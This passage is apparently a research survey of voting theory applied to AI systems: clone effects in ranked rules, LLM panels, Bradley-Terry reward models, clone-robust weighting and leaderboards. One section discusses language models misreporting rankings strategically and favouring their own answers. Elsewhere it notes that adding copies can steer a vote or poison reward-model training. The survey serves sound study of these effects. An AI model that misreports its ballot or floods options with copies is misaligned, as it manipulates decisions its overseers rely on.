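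Kemeny-Young, the rule that did best, would not be safe from copies either. For the 23 voters from the start, the order B, C, A contradicts the voters 30 times and the next best, C, A, B, contradicts them 32 times, so B wins under Kemeny-Young. If A is replaced by four versions that every voter ranks together, the order that starts with B contradicts the voters 90 times and the order that starts with C 89 times, leaving out disagreements among the four versions, which are the same in both cases. Copying A, which was last in the original order, therefore changes the winner from B to C.

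### Choosing an answer by ranked vote

In 2024, ranked ballots were rare in systems built from several language models. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) surveyed 52 such systems in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*. Most of them either gave one model the final say or chose the answer with the most first-choice votes. To their knowledge, no system that held a vote used full rankings.

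Zhao and colleagues then tried ranked voting on three multiple-choice tests. In each panel, ten copies of one model ranked the possible answers independently, and the baseline was the top choice on one randomly chosen ballot. With GPT-4, the baseline was correct on 75.6 per cent of the MMLU questions. The Borda count, instant runoff and Ranked Pairs each raised this to 81.9 per cent, and plurality raised it to 82.5 per cent. With Qwen-1.5-110B, an open model from Alibaba, the baseline was 72.8 per cent, and no voting rule changed it by more than 0.1 percentage points.

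The choice between ranked rules made little difference. The Borda count and Ranked Pairs were within 1.4 percentage points of each other in all 24 combinations of eight models and three tests, and neither consistently beat plurality. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten choices per question, the Borda count was 2.3 points better than plurality with one small model and 1.6 points worse with another.

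Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, found a clearer benefit. They adapted *self-consistency*, in which a model works through the same question several times and the most frequent answer wins. In their version, the model ranks several possible answers each time, and a voting rule combines eight of these rankings. They compared instant runoff, the Borda count and Nauru's points scale, which they took from search engine research, where it is called reciprocal rank.

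The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on six tests for three of the ten models.

| Model | Most frequent answer | Instant runoff | Borda count | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.0 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.9 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 87.3 |

All three ranked voting rules beat picking the most frequent answer for each of the ten models. The Borda count was always the weakest of the three, scoring 0.2 to 1.1 points below the best. The gains were close to zero with GPT-4 Turbo, the most capable model in the experiment, and may be even smaller with the much stronger models of 2026.

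Some of the benefit probably comes from the prompt rather than the voting. To get rankings, Wang and colleagues showed the model worked examples of weighing up each possible answer. When they limited each ballot to a single answer, which turns a ranked vote into an ordinary one, their method still beat the baseline on WikiData, a test of factual knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it needed at least two answers per ballot to beat the baseline.

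Neither paper adds a duplicate option in its main experiments. Multiple-choice tests are also poorly suited to studying the problem, because test writers try to make the choices different.

Three of the tests that Wang and colleagues used are open-ended, so each run of the model produces its own list of answers, usually four or five. Duplicates can also arise here when runs word the same answer differently. Suppose eight runs answer a question about the language of Cameroon, and each ranks five candidates, with five points for first place and one for last. Five runs put French first and English second, and three do the reverse. French wins by 37 points to 35. But if two of the five runs write "the French language" instead, a program that compares the exact words will treat it as a separate option. French then falls to 27 points, and English wins with 35.

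Copying the log-file plan helped it under the Borda count because both versions were on every ballot. Here each ballot contains only one version, so the copies split the points, much as they split votes under plurality voting. Merging answers that mean the same thing would solve both problems.

### Would a model misreport its ranking?

Everything so far assumes that the models rank sincerely. In the server example with cheaper storage as the third action, deleting the files (B) beat asking the owner (A) by 7 points to 6. If one of the three models that want to ask the owner puts B last instead of second, A and B tie at 6. If the tie-breaking rule favours A, that single false ballot changes the result.

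*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether language models misreport their rankings to get a better result. The model receives a "true" ranking, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule. It then submits a ballot, and a program tries every possible ballot to check whether a better result was available. The 600 elections have three to five options and are divided equally between plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff, Copeland's rule and approval voting, in which voters mark the options they find acceptable. By design, the model can get a better result by misreporting its ranking in half of the elections, so that share does not indicate how often such opportunities arise.

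Four prompts give the model different instructions. One asks it to vote according to its true ranking, and another asks it to use any valid ballot to get the best winner it can. The third reminds it that honest voting is important for collective decisions. The last tells it that it is an expert in computational social choice who must find the best ballot.

The design calls for 9,600 responses from four models, but the paper contains none. It gives rates only for simple reference strategies. In elections where a profitable misreport exists, a ballot chosen at random is one 22 per cent of the time, ranging from 13 per cent under the Borda count to 30 per cent under instant runoff. These percentages measure the share of possible ballots that would work, and Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues stress that the figures aren't predictions about language models.

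Earlier work suggests the opposite order for voters that can learn. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, cited by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant runoff was difficult. Perhaps few false ballots work under the Borda count, but those that do follow a simple pattern, such as putting the main rival last.

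In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, models tended to rank their own answers higher than the other models did, though not necessarily for strategic reasons. On the general questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked its own answers 3.2 on average, while the other five models ranked them 4.1. The figures were 3.0 and 3.9 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 2.5 and 2.9 for the November version of GPT-4o. The models may simply have preferred their own writing style.

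When Gao and colleagues removed each model's judgement of its own answer and applied Kemeny-Young again, no model's average position on these questions moved by more than about a third of a place. However, a version of GPT-4o could still favour the answers of the other two versions, because Gao and colleagues did not remove those judgements.

A model that supplies options as well as ballots can help the plan it ranks highest win by adding copies of it, without misreporting its ranking.

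### When copies are evidence

Duplicate answers are sometimes useful evidence. If three models work separately on a calculation and all get 12, their agreement is a reason to believe the answer is 12. A developer who deletes two of the answers as duplicates loses that evidence.

The remedy is to merge near-duplicate answers into one option and record how many models proposed it. That count is a vote in which each model's answer is its ballot. Self-consistency works the same way, except that it counts answers from repeated runs of one model.

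The count's value as evidence depends on where the copies came from. Agreement among three models from different companies is good evidence if they reached the answer by different routes, but five wordings of one answer that a developer requested from a single model provide none. Repeated runs of one model lie somewhere in between, and *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) works out what such runs can and can't achieve.

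Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability *p*₁ and each wrong answer *k* with probability *p*ₖ. It answers the question *N* times independently, and the most frequent answer wins. If the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one, the chance that it wins is at least

1 − Σ over wrong answers *k* of exp(−*N*(√*p*₁ − √*p*ₖ)²).

Take a model that is right half the time, gives one wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent of the time. With 100 runs, the formula guarantees that the correct answer wins at least 92 per cent of the time. (With eight runs the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing, though the real chance may still be good.)

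Swapping the first two probabilities gives the correct answer 30 per cent and a wrong one 50. A matching formula then shows that the correct answer has at most an 8 per cent chance of winning after 100 runs. More runs make it more certain that the model's most likely answer wins, whether or not that answer is right. A hundred runs of one model are therefore much stronger evidence of what the model tends to answer than of the truth.

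A second model that scores answers can correct some of these errors. Nguyen and colleagues analyse a rule that adds up the scores of every copy of an answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. With enough runs, the winner is the answer with the highest product of frequency and average score. If the correct answer appears 30 per cent of the time with an average score of 0.9, and a wrong one appears 50 per cent of the time with an average of 0.5, the products are 0.27 and 0.25, so the correct answer wins although it is less frequent.

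This reasoning applies less well to actions than to answers. If seven out of ten proposed plans delete the log files, that may show only that deleting files is the most familiar way to free up disk space. Proposing deletion doesn't mean a model considered asking the owner first and decided against it. A developer can still merge the seven plans into one option, but having the models rank the merged list would be a better way to find out what they prefer than counting proposals.

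### Numerical scores instead of rankings

Numerical scores seem to avoid the clone problem. Suppose each of the five models scores every action out of ten, and the system chooses the action with the highest average. If asking the owner averages 7.0 and deleting the files averages 6.8, the system asks the owner. Adding a slower version of the delete command, with an average of 6.8 or less, doesn't change the other two averages, so the system still asks the owner.

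The evidence on score averaging is mixed. Zhao and colleagues tested it under the name range voting, which picks the option with the highest total score. It was less accurate than the Borda count in 18 of the 24 comparisons, more accurate in five and equally accurate in one. Some small models did much worse with scores. Llama 3 8B answered 70.0 per cent of the questions in a school science test correctly with the Borda count and 44.4 per cent with scores. For the larger models, the gap was seldom more than one or two percentage points in either direction, and Llama 3 70B did better with scores on all three tests. The smaller models may have done worse partly because they failed to turn their preferences into sensible scores.

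Protection against clones also depends on the scores staying the same when a copy is added. A judge that sees one answer at a time and keeps no memory of the others meets this condition by design. Nguyen and colleagues use a model that scores each sample separately. Zhao and colleagues tested models that saw all the choices at once, so a copy could in principle have changed the scores of the other options.

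Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite research by Yang and others which found that language models' votes depend on the order of the options and on the voting method. That doesn't establish that a duplicate changes numerical scores, and Zhao and colleagues did not vary the list to test this. A simple test would be to have the same judges score the same answers with and without a duplicate on the list.

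Putting judges' scores on a common scale can also bring back the problem of near-duplicates. A developer may want to do this because some judges use a wider range of marks than others. Subtracting each judge's average is harmless because it shifts all of that judge's scores equally, but dividing by the spread of the scores lets duplicates change a judge's influence on the result. Adding a copy of an answer that a judge scored near its average reduces the spread of that judge's scores, so the division gives that judge more influence.

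Random error in the scores causes a less obvious problem. Suppose asking the owner deserves a 7.0 and deleting the files a 6.8, but the panel's average for each option contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, deleting the files scores higher 39 per cent of the time. With ten equally good versions of the delete plan, each with its own error, the chance that at least one beats asking the owner is about 84 per cent. The chance rises because the delete plan has ten opportunities to receive a favourable error, even though adding versions to the list does not change how the judges score any option.

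Nguyen and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a rule that picks the answer with the single highest score, assuming that each answer's scores follow a normal distribution. As the number of samples grows, the answer whose scores vary most becomes almost certain to win, even if its average score is lower. Averaging the scores of all versions of a plan before comparing it with other plans would remove this advantage, but the developer would first have to identify the versions.

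### Near-copies among the voters

Zhao and colleagues gave all ten voters on each panel the same model, with a short prefix such as "You are the 3rd rater" to tell them apart. Ten Qwen-1.5-110B voters did no better than one. GPT-4 gained more than six points on MMLU, so its runs must have differed enough to cancel out some of each other's errors.

On moral choices, repeated runs of a model can be almost identical. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' answers to 14 choices with those from earlier experiments on people. In each case, two patients needed the same kidney, and they differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependent relatives. Each model went through the series 60 times. Eight models departed from their own usual choice in between 0.2 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.2 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of replies. Among the human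 participants, 17 per cent of replies went against the majority. Runs of one model are therefore far more alike than different people's answers, so a developer who asks the same model five times gets something close to a single vote.

When two patients competing for a kidney differed only in the number of dependants, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 preferred the one with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer, against the human majority. A panel of these three models with one vote each would choose the patient with more dependants. If the developer added two more copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the panel would choose the patient with fewer, by three votes to two.

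Independence of clones doesn't protect against duplicate voters, and adding options changes little. If three of the five voters rank the same option first, plurality, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule all choose it. Under the Borda count, the other two voters occasionally prevail, as they did with the cheaper storage, but they can do so just as easily when the three in the majority are different models with good reasons to agree.

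Faulty voters do much less harm when their errors are independent. Zhao and colleagues replaced members of a ten-voter panel with voters who cast random ballots, and found that most voting rules kept working until about four of the ten voted randomly. Random votes scatter over all the options and partly cancel out, whereas copies of a model that make the same mistake all vote for the same wrong answer.

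Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each model is right 70 per cent of the time.

| Panel of five, deciding by majority | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| Three identical copies and two independent models | 70% |
| The same panel, with the three copies sharing one vote | 78% |
| Five independent models | 84% |

In the first panel the copies always agree, so they decide every question and the other two models have no effect. Sharing one vote among the copies recovers a little more than half of the loss. Replacing two copies with independent models recovers all of it, and the replacements needn't be as accurate. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, the panel is still right 78 per cent of the time.

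Real models are rarely either identical or independent. For numerical scores, a standard formula covers the cases in between. If the errors of every two judges have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* judges reduces the random error as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, five judges are worth about one and a half independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than 1.7. With a correlation of 0.2, five judges are worth nearly three.

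Choosing the weights requires a measure of how similar the models are. Agreement on wrong answers is more informative than overall agreement, especially when there are many different ways to be wrong. Two excellent judges will agree most of the time because both are right, and cutting their votes for that reason would be a mistake. A developer can measure how often models share mistakes on questions with known answers, then count two models that often do so as one voter or one and a half.

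A choice such as who should get the kidney has no answer key, so the developer can't tell from the data whether models that agree share an error or an insight. The developer has to use indirect signs, such as whether two models come from the same company or whether one is an updated version of the other. By that standard, Gao and colleagues' panel contained two families with three votes each. Giving each family one vote would treat the three versions of GPT-4o as copies, but it would also treat Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku as copies, and these two may not judge alike. It would also leave only two votes, which can tie when the families disagree. A better panel would include models from more companies, although models with different names may still share training data and make the same mistakes.

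## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

Much of what an AI system does depends on votes its developers collected during training, before any panel of models votes on a particular decision. In these training votes, people or AI models compare two answers at a time, and the standard way of combining the results is a form of the Borda count.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. (In constitutional AI, a language model picks instead.) The developer uses a large collection of these choices to train a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and learns to give high scores to the kinds of answer that annotators chose. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

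### Why the scores follow the Borda count

To fit the scores, developers usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance that an annotator picks answer *y* over answer *z* depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance of picking *y* over *z* = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

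This model suits annotators who share one standard and sometimes make mistakes. If they want different things, a single score has to combine their views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of how it does so.

Take a single prompt. Let D(*y*) be the share of the sampled answers that are *y*, and P(*y*, *z*) the share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*. The *average win rate* of *y* is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random answer from the sample:

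W(*y*) = Σ over answers *z* of D(*z*) × P(*y*, *z*),

where a comparison of *y* with itself counts as one half. If all answers are equally common, this puts them in the same order as the Borda count.

The theorem assumes that the developer knows P for every pair and can give each answer any score at all. The Bradley-Terry scores then rank the answers exactly by average win rate. To see why, start with the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss:

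L = −Σ over pairs *y*, *z* of D(*y*) × D(*z*) × P(*y*, *z*) × log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)).

The loss is high when the scores make common choices look improbable. If the score of one answer *y* rises slightly and the other scores stay fixed, the loss changes at the rate

D(*y*) × Σ over *z* of D(*z*) × [σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − P(*y*, *z*)].

At the minimum this rate is zero for every answer, which means that

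W(*y*) = Σ over *z* of D(*z*) × σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)).

The right-hand side is the average win rate that the scores predict for *y*. The formula is the same for every answer, and its value always rises with *r*(*y*), so one answer has a higher average win rate than another exactly when it has a higher score.

The last equation also shows that the scores reproduce every answer's average win rate but can be wrong about any particular pair, as long as the errors for each answer cancel out.

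Halpern and colleagues trace the last equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and so did several later writers. All of them assumed the results really came from a Bradley-Terry model. The closest earlier statement of the theorem is in a 2009 paper by Lowell Anderson and others on Borda voting and Zermelo's method.

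*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the result to RLHF with *hidden context*, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a company trains an assistant to help high-school students with college applications and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no data on who made each choice, so it learns to score information about the grant low. This helps most students a little but greatly harms the few who need the grant.

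Numerical ratings would handle this example better because pairwise choices don't record how much an answer matters to the person choosing. If each student rated the answers and the developer fitted the scores by least squares, each answer's score would approach its average rating, so a few very high ratings from low-income students would raise an answer's score.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A single reward model trained on both sets of choices has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, and it does so by average win rate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that this happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's values.

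### How often each answer appears

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared. The version by Halpern and colleagues lets some answers be more common than others, which makes duplicates relevant. An idea's frequency in the sample partly reflects the model's habits and the developer's filtering.

Suppose annotators compare three ways of dealing with the full disk: asking the owner (*a*), deleting the log files (*b*) and buying a bigger disk (*c*). Sixty per cent prefer *a* to *b*, 60 per cent prefer *a* to *c*, and 70 per cent prefer *b* to *c*, the same percentages as among the ten voters whose Borda winner changed when *c* had two copies. The difference between the average win rates of *a* and *b* is

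W(*a*) − W(*b*) = 0.1 × [D(*a*) + D(*b*) − D(*c*)].

Asking the owner therefore outranks deleting the files only when *c* makes up less than half of the sampled answers. The table shows how the best-fitting scores change as *c* becomes more common. In the last column, *a* and *b* each make up a fifth of the sample.

| Comparison | Annotators' preference | Predicted by the scores, all answers equally common | Predicted by the scores, *c* is 60% of the sample |
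|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 60% | 53% | 48% |
| *a* over *c* | 60% | 67% | 64% |
| *b* over *c* | 70% | 63% | 66% |

Even when the answers are equally common, the scores are wrong about all three pairs. When *c* is over-represented, the scores also put *a* and *b* in the wrong order.

The scores of *a* and *b* differ by less than 0.15 in both columns, but the next stage of training can magnify small gaps. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the finished language model gives each answer a probability proportional to

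(its probability before training) × exp(β × *r*(*y*)),

where β controls how hard training pushes towards high scores. With β = 10 and equally common answers, training makes asking the owner about four times as likely, relative to deleting the files, as it was before. With the extra copies of *c*, training cuts that ratio to less than half of its original value.

Ranking deletion first would make sense if the goal were simply to beat the current model's answers as often as possible. If the model currently suggests a bigger disk 60 per cent of the time, a plan's average win rate measures how often people would prefer it to the model's answer. Deleting the files wins 60 per cent of those comparisons and asking the owner wins 58. But a model that has learned to avoid *c* has to choose between *a* and *b*, and most annotators prefer *a*. The justification also fails if the extra copies came from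 elsewhere, such as from a developer who added paraphrases to enlarge the dataset.

### When copies do no harm

Copies can't change the order of the answers if one Bradley-Terry scale fits everyone's choices taken together. The correct scores then make every term in square brackets in the proof zero. The frequencies D only multiply these terms, so the same scores are best however common each answer is. Copies still change the average win rates, but not their order.

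Annotators prefer *a* to *b* by 3 to 2 and *b* to *c* by 7 to 3. On a single scale these odds would multiply, so annotators would prefer *a* to *c* by 7 to 2, or 78 per cent of the time. They actually do so 60 per cent of the time, so no single scale fits all three results. If the figure were 78 per cent, asking the owner would outrank deleting the files even if *c* made up 99 per cent of the sample.

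A developer can check for problems by testing whether the odds multiply in this way on groups of three answers. Another tool, *distributional preference learning* by Siththaranjan and colleagues, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. The range is wide where annotators' standards conflict. On the Anthropic data, the method identified answers on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A wide range could show a developer where copies are likely to matter, though it doesn't undo their effect.

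The protection depends on showing annotators two answers at a time. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) analyse what can go wrong when annotators see more than two. Their main example uses the answers "dog", "cat" and "feline", where "cat" and "feline" mean the same thing. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer cats (an invented figure). In pairs, "cat" and "feline" each beat "dog" by 60 to 40 and tie with each other. A reward model can fit these results exactly by giving "cat" and "feline" the same score, so including "feline" does no harm.

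If the annotators see all three answers and pick one, the cat lovers divide between their two words, so "dog" gets 40 per cent of the choices and the other two get 30 each. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the ratio between two answers' shares of the choices stays the same whatever other answers are available. (This is the "IIA" of the title. Arrow's condition is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns how a rule combines people's rankings, not how people choose.) Under this assumption "dog" gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer a cat. The two cat words split the vote, as the two floors of the Chinese restaurant did under plurality.

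Developers who want more than one choice from each reading can avoid this problem by asking annotators to rank several answers and converting each ranking into pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe this as common practice. A cat lover's ranking then counts as a win for both cat words over "dog".

### Where real training departs from the theorem

In practice, a developer never knows the win rate of every pair. Language models often write new answers for each comparison, so most answers appear only once. The reward model has to learn from groups of similar answers, so what it learns depends on how often each group appears. If half of the sampled answers recommend buying a bigger disk, even if all are worded differently, the model learns mostly how other plans compare with that one.

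A real reward model also can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. It can therefore violate a basic guarantee of voting rules, that an option everyone prefers to another ranks above it. Suppose a reward model can score answers only by length, and annotators usually prefer the longer of two answers. The model learns to reward length, so it ranks a longer answer above a shorter one even when every annotator prefers the shorter one. The unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit never reverses a unanimous preference in this way.

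Real reward models take in far more than length, but they can have the same problem. Halpern and colleagues report that Ge and others proved it can arise whenever the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, and that Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. Training has to find one set of parameters for all the comparisons at once, so the resulting model can contradict a unanimous preference if few other comparisons depend on the same features. The link with the Borda count is therefore only approximate in practice.

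Many developers also change the data before training. If several annotators compare the same two answers, the developer may keep only the majority's choice and discard the minority's as noise. A 60 per cent preference then counts the same as a unanimous one. An answer's average win rate becomes the share of its comparisons that it wins by majority, so the scores follow Copeland's rule instead of the Borda count.

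Majority labels would improve the result in the full-disk example. A majority prefers asking the owner to each of the other two answers, so it stays on top however many copies of the bigger-disk answer are in the sample. But majority labels don't help if the majority preferences form a cycle, where *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. Each answer then wins one contest, and adding a copy of *c* gives *b* a second win.

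### A definition of robustness for reward models

Tideman's definition of clones doesn't transfer easily to reward models, because annotators seldom rank a whole list and two paraphrases are rarely identical. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define near-clones by their content. They represent each answer as a point in space. A developer can use an *embedding* for this, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts lie close together. They assume that each annotator has similar opinions of answers that are close together.

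A training method is *robust to near-clones* if it meets the following condition for every set of answers and every tolerance δ, however small. There must be a distance ε such that, after the developer adds one new answer within ε of an existing one,

1. the new answer and its neighbour have scores within δ of each other, and
2. no existing answer's score has moved by more than δ.

The definition applies only when the win rates in the data match those in the whole annotator population. With few comparisons, adding a copy also adds information about what people prefer, so the scores should change.

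This definition is stricter than Tideman's conditions, which protect only the choice of winner. It protects every score, because training the language model uses all of them. But it requires only that some safe distance exist and sets no minimum, so a method could pass even if it were robust only to differences far smaller than a one-word change.

A neural network tends to meet the first condition without special effort, because it usually gives similar texts similar scores. Standard training fails the second. To prove this, Procaccia and colleagues use three answers and three types of annotator:

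| Share of annotators | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 30% | *c* | *a* | *b* |
| 30% | *b* | *c* | *a* |

Each annotator follows their own Bradley-Terry model. They choose their favourite over their second choice, and their second choice over their last, with odds of 10 to 1, and their favourite over their last with odds of 100 to 1. Across the population, *a* beats *b* 64 per cent of the time, *b* beats *c* 64 per cent, and *c* beats *a* 55 per cent. These preferences form a cycle, so no single scale can fit them, even though each annotator's preferences fit a scale.

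Adding up each answer's win rates, with one half for the comparison with itself, gives 1.59 for *a*, 1.50 for *b* and 1.41 for *c*. Adding an exact copy of *c* to the list changes the scores to 2.04 for *a*, 2.14 for *b*, and 1.91 each for *c* and its copy. *b* now scores higher than *a* because it wins 64 per cent of its comparisons with the copy, while *a* wins only 45 per cent. At least one of the scores of *a* and *b* must have changed by some fixed amount. No choice of ε can prevent this, because the copy is at distance zero from the original.

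### Weighting answers by the space around them

A developer can merge exact copies before training. Merging near-copies requires a cut-off, and nearly identical answers on either side of it would be treated very differently. Procaccia and colleagues instead propose weights that change gradually. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the sample. A comparison between two answers then counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

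The paper illustrates this with answers at three corners of a square with sides of length one, then adds a near-copy of the answer at the top right corner, a tenth of the way along the top edge from that corner.

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| Bottom right (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Top right (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Near-copy (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

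The near-copy takes almost all of its neighbour's weight because it lies between the corner and the rest of the square. The pair's combined weight, which is what matters for the other two answers, rises from 0.375 to 0.420, whereas under ordinary training its share of the sample would rise from a third to a half.

Weighted training ranks answers by their weighted average win rate, with each opponent weighted by the share of the space it occupies rather than how often it appears in the sample. In the proof's example, if *a*, *b* and *c* start with a third each and the copy takes half of *c*'s share, the averages stay at 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, and *a* still ranks first. When the sampled answers are spread evenly over the space, the weights are equal and the method is the same as ordinary training.

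Procaccia and colleagues prove that weighted training is robust to near-clones by their definition. Their bound on how much the scores can change shrinks with the square root of the distance between the copy and the original, so halving the permitted change requires a copy four times as close. The bound also gets weaker as the smallest weight in the sample shrinks. Each copy takes weight from its neighbours, so the guarantee weakens as paraphrases of an answer accumulate.

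The weighted result also still depends partly on the list of answers. In the full-disk example, asking the owner now outranks deleting the files (*b*) as long as buying a bigger disk (*c*) has less than half of the total weight. If *c* is so unlike the other plans that more than half of the space lies closest to it, *b* wins even without any copies. The outcome no longer depends on how many times a model suggested *c*, but it does depend on how the embedding arranges the plans and where the developer draws the edges of the space.

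### The "Describe Paris" experiment

Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on generated text. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write answers to the request "Describe Paris" and to simulate the annotators who compared them. Each answer focused on romance, art or food, and the prompts specified how much each simulated annotator cared about each topic.

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
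|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

This is the circle from the proof, with romance as *a*, art as *b* and food as *c*. For each comparison, the model wrote new descriptions for two randomly drawn topics (possibly the same one twice). It then picked one of the two descriptions in the role of an annotator, whose type was drawn at random according to its share of the population.

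They built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each, using the same annotator types. The first used the three topics. The second added "restaurants" as a fourth, which raised the share of descriptions about eating from a third to about half.

Another OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, converted the descriptions into embeddings, which the researchers reduced to 1,500 dimensions. To estimate each description's weight, they drew 100,000 random points from the space and counted how many were nearest to that description. The reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. They trained it for 500 steps on each dataset, with and without the weights, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

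Under standard training, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average score on the first dataset, and those focused on art had the highest on the second. Under weighted training, each topic's average score was roughly the same on both datasets.

The theorem predicts the reversal under standard training. If the simulated annotators always follow their instructions, romance beats art 70 per cent of the time, art beats food 70 per cent, and food beats romance 60 per cent. The average win rates are then 0.53 for romance and 0.50 for art on the first dataset, and 0.50 and 0.55 on the second. Romance leads art only when food and restaurants make up less than 40 per cent of the descriptions, which is true of the first dataset but not the second.

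The experiment is still a useful check, because the effect of duplicates appeared even though several of the theorem's assumptions didn't hold. Each description appeared in only one comparison, the reward model was a neural network that couldn't set every score freely, and a description of restaurants isn't an exact copy of one about food.

The success of the weights is harder to interpret because it depends on what counts as the space of possible answers. The main test used a cube with sides of length one, which Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge may contain many points that don't correspond to any reasonable answer. In 1,500 dimensions, a typical random point in the cube is about 22 units from the corner at zero, while embeddings from this model have a length of one before the reduction. Nearly all the random points were therefore probably far from every description. The description nearest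 to such a point is mainly the one that extends furthest in the point's direction, so an unusual description in the middle of the range could get almost no weight.

Procaccia and colleagues repeated the test in a smaller space, limited to points whose every coordinate was within a factor of two of the same coordinate in some real description. Romance again ranked first on both datasets. The result is therefore less likely to be an artifact of the cube, although both tests used the same topics and circle of preferences.

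### How far this applies to real reward models

Procaccia and colleagues say that they designed their experiment to show one case in which clones cause a problem, and that it doesn't show how common clones are in practice. They chose a single prompt and steered the answers towards separate topics. They note that without this steering, descriptions of Paris would probably mix food, art and romance, and the topics might not compete so sharply. The effect also depends on the annotators. A circle among three groups of similar size is close to the worst case, although the full-disk example shows that copies can matter without such a circle.

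The theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of answers. The researchers suggest grouping similar answers first and treating each group as one option, so that every option appears in more comparisons. Some groups could still be near-copies of each other, and the result would depend on how the developer formed the groups.

Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance measure and space of answers. With the weights, a developer doesn't have to find duplicates one by one, but someone still has to decide when two answers count as close. An embedding may place "delete the old log files" very near "do not delete the old log files", since the texts differ by only two words. Annotators would judge these answers quite differently, which breaks the assumption that opinions change gradually with distance. The weights would then treat two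 opposite instructions as near-copies and reduce the influence of both.

The weights also don't help measure strength of preference. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover a population's average rewards from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data and only two types of annotator and two answers. If everyone values *b* 0.69 points more than *a*, they choose *a* a third of the time. If half of the annotators value *b* 6.9 points more and the other half value it 0.69 points less, *a* also wins a third of the time. The average advantage of *b* is 0.69 points in the first population and 3.1 in the second, but the comparisons are the same in both. A reward model that ignores copies could therefore still miss how much the Pell Grant matters to the students who need it.

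Copies can arise by accident or through adversarial manipulation, and Procaccia and colleagues mention both in their published abstract. Someone who can add answers to a training set could exploit the effect of copies without controlling the annotators.

A developer with a real preference dataset can measure the effect by grouping the answers to each prompt by meaning, then training one reward model on all the comparisons and another with each group weighted as a single answer. Where the two models prefer different courses of action, asking annotators to compare those two actions would show which model agrees with the majority.

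## Leaderboards that rank AI models

Average win rates also shape public leaderboards, and these influence which AI models people deploy. The options on a leaderboard are AI models, and the voters are users or test prompts.

### From battles to ratings

In each battle on Chatbot Arena, a user votes on two unnamed models' answers to the user's prompt or declares a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain how the site turns these battles into ratings. It started with the Elo system from chess, which predicts that model A beats model B with probability

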